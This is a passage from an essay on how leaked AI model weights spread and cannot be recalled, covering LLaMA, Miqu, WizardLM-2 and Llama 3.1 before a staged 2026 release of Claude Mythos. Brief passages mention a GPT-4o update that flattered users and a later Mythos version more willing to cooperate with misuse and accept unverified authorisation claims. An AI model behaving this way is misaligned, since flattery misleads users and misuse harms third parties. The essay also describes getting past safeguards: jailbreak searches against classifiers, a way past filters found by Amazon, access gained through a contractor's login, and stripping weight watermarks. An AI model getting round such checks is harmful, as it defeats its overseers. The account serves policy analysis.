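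This legal weakness probably made little difference to the takedowns, because hosting companies do not investigate whether a copyright claim is sound. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the company checks little beyond whether a notice meets the formal requirements. A user can send a counter notice, for example on the ground that the sender doesn't own the copyright, and GitHub then restores the page after 10 to 14 days unless the sender sues. A counter notice would have forced Meta either to give way or to risk a ruling on whether it owned the copyright in LLaMA. But the user would have risked a lawsuit against one of the largest companies in the world, so a doubtful claim could still work.

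A clear legal right to the weights would have helped Meta act against companies, which can be identified and sued. It would have done much less to stop the torrent, since film studios clearly own their films and still can't remove them from BitTorrent.

### What people built in four weeks

By the end of March, programmers and university researchers had removed most of the obstacles The Verge had described, and they needed very little money to do it.

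Developers first reduced the hardware needed to run LLaMA. On 10 March, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs the model on ordinary processors with its weights quantised to 4 bits. This required no retraining, so users needed only a computer they might already own. The programmer Simon Willison soon had the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. By 5 April Justine (2023), another contributor, had helped to change how the program loads its files so that models start faster.

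Llama.cpp contained none of Meta's weights, and its developers told new users to request them from Meta, so there was nothing in it for a takedown notice about the weights to remove. The program also gave many more people a reason to keep a copy of the weights. Stored at 4 bits per weight, the smallest model takes up about as much space as a film.

On 13 March a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions with good responses, for less than $500, and trained LLaMA on them for less than $100. This combined distillation from OpenAI's model with weights Meta had already trained. In the team's early tests, Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model that had written its examples. On 6 March Presser had guessed that everyone would have their own version of ChatGPT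 within a year or two, and Alpaca provided a rough version after one week.

Stanford withheld Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, and it soon closed the public demonstration because of false answers and rising costs. But it published the examples and the training code, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA could have repeated the work even if Meta had persuaded Stanford to delete Alpaca.

Researchers from several universities, including Berkeley, released a stronger model called Vicuna on 30 March. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, and estimated the training cost at around $300. They asked GPT-4 to grade the answers, and it rated Vicuna at about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team said this was not a rigorous test. GPT-4 may also give high grades to a model that imitates ChatGPT's style.

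To respect Meta's licence, the Vicuna team at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to the original file. This gave everyone who wanted Vicuna a reason to get LLaMA, with or without permission. Other people soon posted complete versions. Under a 4-bit copy on Hugging Face, edmundronald started a discussion titled *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?* One user wondered why anybody would want a torrent when the download was already fast. Two rounds of notices had taught people to keep spare copies, and another user suggested that a torrent would protect this one if Meta had the page removed. A third said a torrent already existed.

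By April, recalling LLaMA would have meant finding many different files. Fine-tuning or quantising a model produces a new file with a different fingerprint, so a search for the original will not find it.

The leak was only partly responsible for this. The universities could have requested LLaMA from Meta, and a developer needs only one legitimate copy to write a program like llama.cpp. Without the leak, much of the same work would probably have appeared, but only approved researchers could have used it. The leak brought in other users, who tested and improved the tools.

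### Meta, the Senate and Llama 2

A Meta spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still "allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research. Others thought the leak would make developers more cautious. Biderman told The Verge that people who ignore the terms of a good-faith release make future releases harder for everyone.

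On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), sent questions to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, given how few protections there were. They found no sign that the company had seriously assessed this risk, and contrasted its brief documentation with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

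Any plan for gradual release ought to answer most of their questions. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done since the leak to track the copies, and whether it had considered hosting the model or letting researchers use it only in a closed environment. The hosted option matters most, because researchers who wanted to measure LLaMA's biases could have done much of their work that way, though those who wanted to examine or retrain the weights would have needed Meta to let them do so on its own machines.

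The senators' comparison of the two companies' products was less convincing. They observed that ChatGPT refused to write a message in which a fraudster poses as somebody's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. But LLaMA had never had any refusal training, so the leak did not remove a safeguard. The senators argued more convincingly that a company can update and control a centralised model when people abuse it, and they acknowledged that open models help researchers find and fix faults.

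Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 with Microsoft. This time anybody could download the weights after accepting a licence, and most businesses could use them commercially. Meta published models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with a version fine-tuned for conversation. Meta banned certain uses in an acceptable use policy.

Meta began releasing its models more openly after the leak, which had shown how much outsiders would do with LLaMA at no cost to the company. There was also little point in repeating a restriction that a torrent had already defeated. But no statement from Meta in the months after the leak cited it as a reason, and a good deal of evidence suggests that it wasn't the cause. The February announcement already spoke of open science and "democratizing access", and Meta had shared earlier language models with researchers in a similar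 way. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, considered open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta's documentation for Llama 2 also dates the start of training to January 2023, before the leak, although that doesn't show how the company then meant to release the model.

Most likely, Meta was already inclined towards openness and the leak made the step easier, though this is a guess about motives. It is more certain that the leak did not push Meta towards the tighter control that Biderman had feared.

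Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, and from then on anyone could lawfully obtain a better model than the leaked LLaMA. Any danger the leak added beyond that from Meta's own later choices was therefore mostly confined to the preceding four and a half months.

### The harm people predicted and the harm they found

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote in a post quoted by The Verge, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried more generally that because nobody knew everything such models could do, each widely available one brought another chance of "a genuinely dangerous feature".

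The Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan observed that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but that there did not seem to be any documented cases. They did not count people who filled websites with AI-written spam or students who cheated, because neither group intended to cause harm.

Three months later, the Senate letter gave few bad examples specific to LLaMA, though the senators had every reason to collect them. People had used the model to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca's demonstration. On serious crime, the senators wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model. *Runaway LLaMA* gives another example, a chatbot called BasedGPT, which users prompted to produce hate speech. Its creator said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately,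 so that example resulted from the research release, not the leak.

This list is short, but the evidence behind it has a large gap. Nothing in a phishing email shows which model wrote it, and Meta has no records of what a criminal does with LLaMA at home. Some of the spam that Ladish predicted may well have come from LLaMA undetected. A large attack, or a fraud that only this model made possible, would have been much harder to miss, and there is no known case of either. On the evidence, the pessimists of March 2023 were wrong about the scale of the harm from this model, but how wrong they were about petty abuse is unclear.

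### ChatBIT

The best-known misuse of a Llama model came later, and people sometimes cite it as a consequence of the leak. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. They had fine-tuned the model on around 100,000 military dialogue records to answer questions and help with intelligence work, and described the tool in a paper that June. They claimed good results in the paper but did not explain how they had measured them, and Reuters could not say whether any military unit used the tool.

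Reuters described ChatBIT's base model as an early Llama with 13 billion parameters, which fits both the original LLaMA and Llama 2. Some later coverage called it Llama 2. Reuters also did not establish how the researchers had obtained the weights. They could have downloaded Llama 2 from Meta's public release, the simplest route and one that required no leak, or they might have obtained the original LLaMA through the torrent, one of the many reposted copies, or an approved application. ChatBIT therefore cannot be counted as harm from the leak.

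ChatBIT is better evidence about withdrawal, because Meta had no means of stopping the Chinese military from using its models. Meta said that any such use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which forbids military applications. It also argued that a single outdated American model hardly mattered when China was spending so heavily on AI. Meta may have been right, but it was then relying on the model being too old to matter.

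### Marginal risk

Meta's defence over ChatBIT is a version of an argument that researchers had already made in detail. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues held that the right measure of an open model's danger is its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. Showing that a model can write a phishing email doesn't establish much by itself, because people can write one without it.

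The paper sets out six steps for such an assessment. An analyst should:

- state the threat, including who would carry it out and how
- estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models
- examine the existing defences
- look for evidence that open models add to the harm in spite of those defences
- ask how easily people could build new defences
- list the assumptions and whatever remains uncertain

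Ladish predicted phishing, which fraudsters were already doing on an enormous scale. Many of them could also get a polite, fluent message from a hosted model, since a request for one often looks innocent. Spam filters and browser warnings work against a bad email or a fake website no matter who wrote the text. LLaMA might have saved fraudsters some effort, and perhaps allowed more personal messages, but difficulty with writing was seldom what stopped them from getting money, which fits the lack of reported cases.

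The argument does not always favour openness. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that existing studies were too limited to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. They judged the added risk substantial for sexual images of real people, because open image models made these much easier to produce and existing defences were poor. The tens of thousands of image-model variants that people made for such fakes support this judgment. Even an image model that is weak by later standards can greatly increase a particular kind of abuse.

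The method is difficult to apply to a long series of models because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If analysts always compare a new model with the last one, they may find a small marginal risk every time while the total grows large. They can avoid this by also comparing each model with the original baseline, but a company defending its newest release has little incentive to do so.

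The LLaMA leak added little risk, for reasons specific to that model and that year. Hosted models were better and easier to use, and researchers had already published open language models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B. LLaMA could not do anything that a government or criminal group was likely to want badly and could not get elsewhere, and Meta was not using filters to block any dangerous ability.

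Each of those facts could be different for a more capable model. Suppose a model could guide a competent biologist through making a pathogen, or find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer might host it with strict monitoring because no public model could do the same. A thief would then gain the entire ability at once, and because no open model could substitute for it, the marginal risk of the leak would be nearly the whole risk. Harm of this kind also need not grow smoothly with capability. A model slightly too weak to help with such a project may cause no deaths, so a hundred harmless leaks of weak models would be little evidence that the first leak of a strong enough model would be harmless.

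The time between a leak and an official release would also matter more if the leaked model were dangerous. Meta published a better model within five months of the LLaMA leak, and nothing terrible happened in between. With a dangerous model, attackers could use it to carry out many computer attacks in five months while defenders were still patching their systems.

BitTorrent would distribute a dangerous model the same way it distributes a harmless one, and copyright notices would be no more effective at stopping it. A larger model would need more expensive machines, although LLaMA's users cut its memory needs to about a quarter within days. Presser did not think his reasons for sharing LLaMA would hold forever. He wrote that his answer to whether he would want strangers experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements was "No, but we're not there yet". He thought such models might become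 dangerous within the following ten years.

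## Miqu and WizardLM-2, two models of 2024 that could not be taken back

Meta's takedown notices removed copies of LLaMA from public sites but did not affect the torrent. Mistral AI lost control of Miqu through a customer it had trusted, and did not try to remove the model when it appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024. That April, Microsoft made a mistake in its release process for WizardLM-2 and deleted the model within hours of publishing it, but other people had already posted copies.

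### An anonymous upload

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called miqudev posted a 70-billion-parameter language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The user described it there as the "First model in the potential series" and gave its prompt format as "Mistral", but did not name the developer. Someone posted a link to the model on 4chan the same day, and VentureBeat thought that person might also have been miqudev.

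Users soon suspected that Miqu came from Mistral, first because it used Mistral's prompt format, the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's in chat training text. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". Second State, a software company, noted that Miqu's benchmark scores were close to those of Mistral Medium. That was Mistral's strongest model, and Mistral had never published its weights.

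These clues were not proof, since anyone fine-tuning a model can adopt Mistral's markers. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, early user tests put Miqu level with or ahead of Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, on most tasks. On EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges emotions in dialogue, its score approached GPT-4's. Some people guessed that Mistral itself had leaked the model as a stunt, because the company had recently released Mixtral through a torrent.

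Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, responded on X in a post that Dataconomy (2024) dates to 31 January. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 because the company wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The main training had ended on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B.

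### What the quantisation and the watermark did

At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. In *miqu-1-70b*, miqudev offered files of 48.8, 41.4 and 25.5 gigabytes, labeled as 5, 4 and 2 bits per weight. The file sizes work out to slightly more, about 5.6, 4.7 and 2.9 bits per weight, partly because this kind of file keeps some weights at higher precision.

Miqu's files were already in the format of llama.cpp, the program that had brought LLaMA to ordinary processors a week after LLaMA leaked, so users could run Miqu on such processors without a similar wait. One user reported running it without a graphics chip on a rented server that cost $30 a month, and getting answers to shorter requests in under a minute.

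Quantisation may also have limited what leaked. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user claimed that Mistral had given its partners only a quantised version. If so, the employee never had the 16-bit original, which would explain why miqudev didn't post it when people asked. Another user, 152334H, then converted the 5-bit file back to 16 bits and published the result as *miqu-1-70b-sf*. The conversion could not restore the detail lost in rounding, but it let people train the model further, because the common fine-tuning tools expect 16-bit weights. It was already available when Mensch made his statement, three days after miqudev's upload.

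The watermark is harder to assess because Mensch did not explain it. A watermark can be a pattern in a model's writing that helps others recognise it as AI-generated. Mensch more likely meant a mark in the weights themselves, which lets a developer recognise a copy and perhaps tell who received it.

In a simple version, the developer would pick ten groups of weights and shift each group very slightly up or down, with a different pattern for each customer. This allows 2^10, or 1,024, patterns. If a copy turned up in public, the developer would subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and read the customer's pattern from the differences.

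Quantisation can damage such a watermark, because rounding tends to erase shifts that are small compared with the gap between the values the format allows. A developer can spread each shift over many thousands of weights, so that a trace survives on average, or train the model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, which rounding is less likely to disturb. One user in the discussion asked whether the leaker had quantised the model to escape the watermark, but that could not be the explanation if Mistral had quantised the file before handing it over.

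Mistral may have used the mark to find the customer. It knew within three days roughly who was responsible, whereas nobody has publicly traced the Stable Diffusion leak among about a thousand researchers. But Mistral had only a few customers, so it could also have found the right one by calling each of them. A mark of this kind identifies a customer's copy, so the developer still needs the customer's help to find the employee who leaked it, or to learn that a thief broke into the customer's computers.

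A leaker who knows about the mark can try to remove it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that fine-tuning or editing an open model's weights can strip out built-in labels that identify the model's output, and a mark that identifies the weights is open to similar attacks. Two customers could also compare their copies to find where they differ. A watermark is probably most useful as a deterrent, since an employee who expects to be caught may hesitate to leak the weights. Once the file is public, the developer can use the mark to learn whom to stop trusting, but not to control the copies.

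### Mistral leaves Miqu online

Mensch, the head of Mistral, proposed an edit titled "Might consider attribution" to the leaker's page rather than asking Hugging Face to take the model down. The leaker, miqudev, accepted the edit, so the page's history lists Mensch as a contributor. The Decoder reported that Mistral seemed to have no plans to remove the model.

A user did ask for its removal, in the Hugging Face thread *Ethical issue(s)*. He argued that leaving it up was disrespectful to Mistral and would make other companies less willing to share their work. In the replies, one person promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, and another said he was putting it on a torrent. After LLaMA, these threats were believable. Mensch never gave his reasons for leaving the model up, but the drawbacks of a takedown would have been enough. It would have achieved very little, and it would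 have lost Mistral goodwill among the programmers who used its open models, over a model the company already considered old.

One commenter was angry with the people who were now demanding the full-precision weights as well. He pointed out that Miqu was an early-access model and might have had deep faults that Mistral had good reason to keep from the public. A leak at that stage releases a model before its developer has finished looking for faults.

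Miqu is still easy to find. The leaker's page was online in November 2025, and in June 2026 the hosting company Featherless still listed the converted copy, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, among the models its customers could run. In August 2026 people could still download *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, a version of a larger derivative that wolfram made by stacking three overlapping 40-layer blocks of Miqu into a model with 120 layers and 103 billion parameters. The download page jokingly warns people not to use the model because it contains leaked weights, and argues that nobody can own weights produced by a machine.

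That page had 28 downloads in the preceding month. Wolfram also tells visitors to use Mistral's "newer, better, official models" instead. Two and a half years after the leak, Mistral still couldn't withdraw Miqu, but it had little reason left to do so.

### How risk grows with the number of holders

Miqu leaked from a trusted-access stage, in which a developer lets only people or organisations it has vetted use a model. OpenAI kept its group of GPT-2 partners small because each partner added to the risk of a leak.

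Suppose each of the n holders of the weights independently has a chance p of leaking them during the stage. The chance that nobody leaks them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Holders | Each has a 0.1% chance of leaking | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
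| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the total risk is small, it is close to n times p, so doubling the number of holders nearly doubles it. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking, a leak becomes more likely than not at 69 holders. Stability AI had about a thousand researchers. To keep the overall risk below 10%, each researcher's chance of leaking would have had to be no more than about 1 in 9,500, which is hard to achieve among people who work in shared laboratories and like to share files.

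The chance of a leak depends on how long a stage lasts as well as on the number of holders. If ten holders each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights in any given month, the chance of a leak within six months is 45%. A longer stage gives the developer more time to find faults, but it also makes a leak more likely.

The formula depends on p, which nobody has measured, and it makes assumptions that real holders don't meet, including that they are all equally careful. If nine holders each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and a tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 20.7%. Dropping the careless holder cuts that to 0.9%, while dropping a careful one barely changes it. Finding the weakest holder therefore helps far more than shortening the list, although the developer may have no idea which one it is. Attackers will be looking for the same holder. And because developers usually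 start with the partners they trust most, later ones are likely to be less careful, so the risk grows faster than the table suggests.

Holders are not independent either. Suppose a hundred of them store the weights with the same cloud company, and the only way to steal the weights is to break into that company. Then either all of them leak or none do. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of any leak is also 1%, compared with 63% if they were independent. Because a single leak does all the damage, this shared weakness is safer than separate weaknesses that give each holder the same 1% chance. But a shared weakness also tends to attract attackers, which raises every holder's chance of leaking and can cancel the advantage.

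It is also unclear whether to count companies or people. Mistral had a few selected customers, which would put it near the top of the table, but any customer's employee who could copy the file was in effect another holder. Mistral vetted companies, and one employee at one of them leaked the model, out of enthusiasm if Mensch was right. Checking whether a company was honest and solvent would not have revealed that risk.

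### Giving partners the weights or a connection

A developer can avoid most of this by letting partners use a hosted model, because users who never receive the weights do not count towards n. Mistral later offered its Mistral Large model through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and Mensch told Gil in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI* that the company gained around a thousand customers almost immediately. Giving the weights to a thousand companies would have put Mistral in the bottom row of the table, whereas hosting the model on Azure added one outside company, Microsoft, to those that had to keep the weights safe.

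An over-enthusiastic employee could still share a password to a hosted model, but once the developer closed the account, outsiders would keep only the answers they had saved. Anthropic gave its vetted partners hosted access when it released Claude Mythos in 2026.

Still, there are reasons to give out weights. A hospital or a bank that cannot send confidential records to somebody else's computers can run a model on its own. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also notes that some research on how models work internally needs the weights themselves, so a developer that only hosts its model will miss what such research might have found. Mistral gave speed as its reason for making the model that leaked. According to Goldman (2025), in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, the company continued to offer both models that customers can download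 and models they can reach only through its service.

For a model that might be dangerous, the choice depends on what the developer wants to learn from its partners. Hosting the model is enough to learn how people use it, where it fails and whether they can prompt it to do something harmful. The much smaller group of researchers who need to examine the weights could work on the developer's premises.

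### WizardLM-2

A developer's own staff can publish weights by mistake, and guarding them against partners and thieves does not prevent this. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, which they described as one of the most powerful open models to date. They had made its largest version by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours after its release.

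OctoAI, a company that hosted open models, dated the announcement to Monday, 15 April. The Information, as quoted by Slashdot, dated it to Tuesday. The team worked in China, so the time difference may explain the discrepancy. Reports agree that the model was taken down within hours, but none gives an exact number.

The team apologised on 16 April in a post that Android Authority reproduces. They wrote that they had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing, because their last release was months ago and they were unfamiliar with the new process. They said they were now completing the test quickly. According to Slashdot's extract from The Information, the rule they had broken requires a Deployment Safety Board to approve any Microsoft model before it is published, after tests of whether the model will do harmful things such as write violent or disturbing content.

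Several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 before it disappeared, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media concluded that it "now effectively can never be removed from the internet", and Microsoft declined to comment. A few hours online gave people plenty of time to copy the model, given that Shawn Presser had needed about half an hour to download all four LLaMA models from Meta's servers.

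OctoAI began offering WizardLM-2 almost as soon as Microsoft announced it. When Microsoft withdrew the weights, OctoAI told its customers why, but kept the model available under another name, labeled "experimental", and ran the toxicity test that Microsoft had not done. Hosting companies can in principle help a developer withdraw a model, but OctoAI did not. On the other hand, it could run the test only because it had the weights. The result could be used to warn customers, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model to the public.

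Microsoft's own researchers put WizardLM-2 online and invited people to download it, so it did not leak in the ordinary sense. It is a better test of withdrawal than LLaMA or Miqu because the developer noticed the problem itself, acted the same day, and controlled the official pages. It is hard to imagine much better conditions for withdrawing published weights, but the withdrawal still failed. OpenAI took five days to undo a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but the rollback reached every user because OpenAI hosted the model.

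The harm was probably small. Mixtral 8x22B was already public, so anyone who wanted a large model to write offensive text could fine-tune that one, and nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 would fail the test. But Microsoft's safety board was supposed to decide such questions before release, and a team bypassed it because they forgot a step. If they had forgotten a test for help with biological weapons, the apology and quick deletion would still have come after the weights were public. A company can guard against this by enforcing its approval rule in software, so that an upload is blocked until someone on the board approves it.

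### Llama 3.1 405B, a day early

Meta planned to publish Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model so far, on 23 July 2024, but a copy appeared on 4chan the day before. The GenAI360 newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* traced the copy to a Hugging Face repository and put its size at almost 820 gigabytes, which is consistent with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each (810 gigabytes).

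Epoch AI, in *Llama 3.1-405B*, ranks the model third among the 67 it was tracking at the model's release. Willison (2024), in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, judged it competitive with the best hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its leak mattered far less than LLaMA's, even though it was a far more capable model.

Meta released the model on schedule, so the leak gave people at most a day's head start. Many would have spent much of that day downloading the file, and few had the hardware to run it, since the weights would not quite fit on ten of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips. Meta had also already decided to publish and had planned no further stage that might reveal a reason to keep the weights private, so the leak did not cut short any learning. Any harm people did with the model after 23 July followed from Meta's decision to publish it. If the file had leaked several months earlier, before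 Meta had completed its safety tests, the company would have lost the chance to act on a bad result.

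## Claude Mythos in 2026, a staged release under the developer's control

Mistral and Microsoft could not take back Miqu and WizardLM-2 because other people had the files. Anthropic released its Claude Mythos models in 2026 without giving customers the weights. No leak of the weights is known, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reported that, according to the company, intruders who entered its business systems in October did not reach them. Because it kept control of the weights, Anthropic could admit users in stages, change the model's filters, and in June switch the model off for everyone within hours. By Anthropic's account, Mythos also had abilities that attackers would badly want, which was hardly true of LLaMA.

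### The stages

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon to people who would be less careful with them, so it gave the model first to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used it through Anthropic's service or one of three cloud companies. By June, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic introduces 'Claude Mythos 5' and 'Claude Fable 5'* (2026), the programme covered about 200 organisations and had reached more than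 15 countries.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | Repair critical software before similar models spread |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone | Offer the model's other abilities with hacking and most biology blocked |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Continue the defensive work without the cyber filters |
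| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Everyone; approved organisations | Improve the models and reduce false alarms |
| 6 October | Three tiers of cyber access | Security professionals who qualify | Fit the level of access to the work |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Everyone; verified organisations | Improve both models under the same division |

The first stage gave defenders time to repair flaws. Whoever discovers an unknown flaw can exploit it until the software's makers learn of it, write a fix and get people to install it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The makers of both had fixed the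 flaws by the time of the announcement.

For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a written description. Nobody can reconstruct the description from the hash. Once the software's makers have fixed a flaw, Anthropic can publish its description, and anyone can check that it matches the hash from April.

This stage lasted nine weeks, until the public got a model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved on from its view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had written in April that defending the world's infrastructure might take years. It had also promised to report within 90 days on what its partners had fixed, and the public release came almost four weeks before that deadline.

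Anthropic had made the release date depend on filters that could block the most dangerous outputs, never on the number of repairs, and it planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. In late May, Help Net Security's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.8, prepares Mythos-class models for all customers* (2026) reported that a wider release still depended on additional cyber safeguards. The nine weeks helped organisations that could run Mythos on their own code. After 9 June, everyone whose software still had flaws depended on filters that Anthropic operated.

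### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic explained at the launch that separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable's traffic for signs of misuse. When they detect an apparent attempt at distillation, or a request about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic informs the user. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards.

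Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. The classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought such jailbreaks were probably impossible to prevent completely, so it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

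The September versions relaxed some of these restrictions. Newsbricks' *Anthropic Launches Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Models* reported 60% fewer false alarms about cybersecurity. Eligible customers could also use Fable 5.1 without having their data stored until Anthropic introduced a system for keeping the data on customers' own servers. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs* instead describes that system as a way to run the models themselves on customers' machines, which could give many more people access to the weights. Newsbricks' version is more plausible because it lists hosted services such as Amazon Bedrock among the places where the system will work.

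Business Today reported that the new Mythos was more likely than earlier models to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Anthropic therefore has to check users' identities before giving them access to the model.

By November the restricted models were no longer far ahead of the ordinary ones. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal test, Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 and 10.2% more than Claude Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for everyday work. Opus 5.5 therefore found about 4% more than Mythos 5.1 (1.144 ÷ 1.102 ≈ 1.04). Anthropic could no longer protect the public just by withholding its best hacking model, and it depended increasingly on filters around models that everyone used.

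### Uninvited users in April

A few people outside the programme, members of a private online forum, gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg story of 21 April summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They had been using the model regularly since the announcement, though not for cybersecurity.

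According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group used the contractor's access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says the group guessed the model's web address.

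The public learned of this because a member of the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. Anthropic said it was investigating and, in a statement in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, that it had found no evidence of activity beyond the outside supplier's systems. On 23 April, sixteen days after the launch, Fortune still described the group as having access. It remains unclear when Anthropic ended that access, or whether it had noticed the group before Bloomberg contacted it.

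Anthropic had failed to keep people it had not approved from using the model. If it first learned of them when Bloomberg called, it had also failed to notice them on a service with only a few dozen customers. Any supplier with a login could give outsiders a way in. But the group did not have the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access through the supplier and search its records of what the group had asked the model.

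### The June suspension

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government issued the order that took it offline. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

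An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. on Friday that it had 90 minutes to do so, but was given no details of the threat. Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

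Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

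The government disagreed with Anthropic about the company's conduct as well as the danger. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later defended the order, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments.

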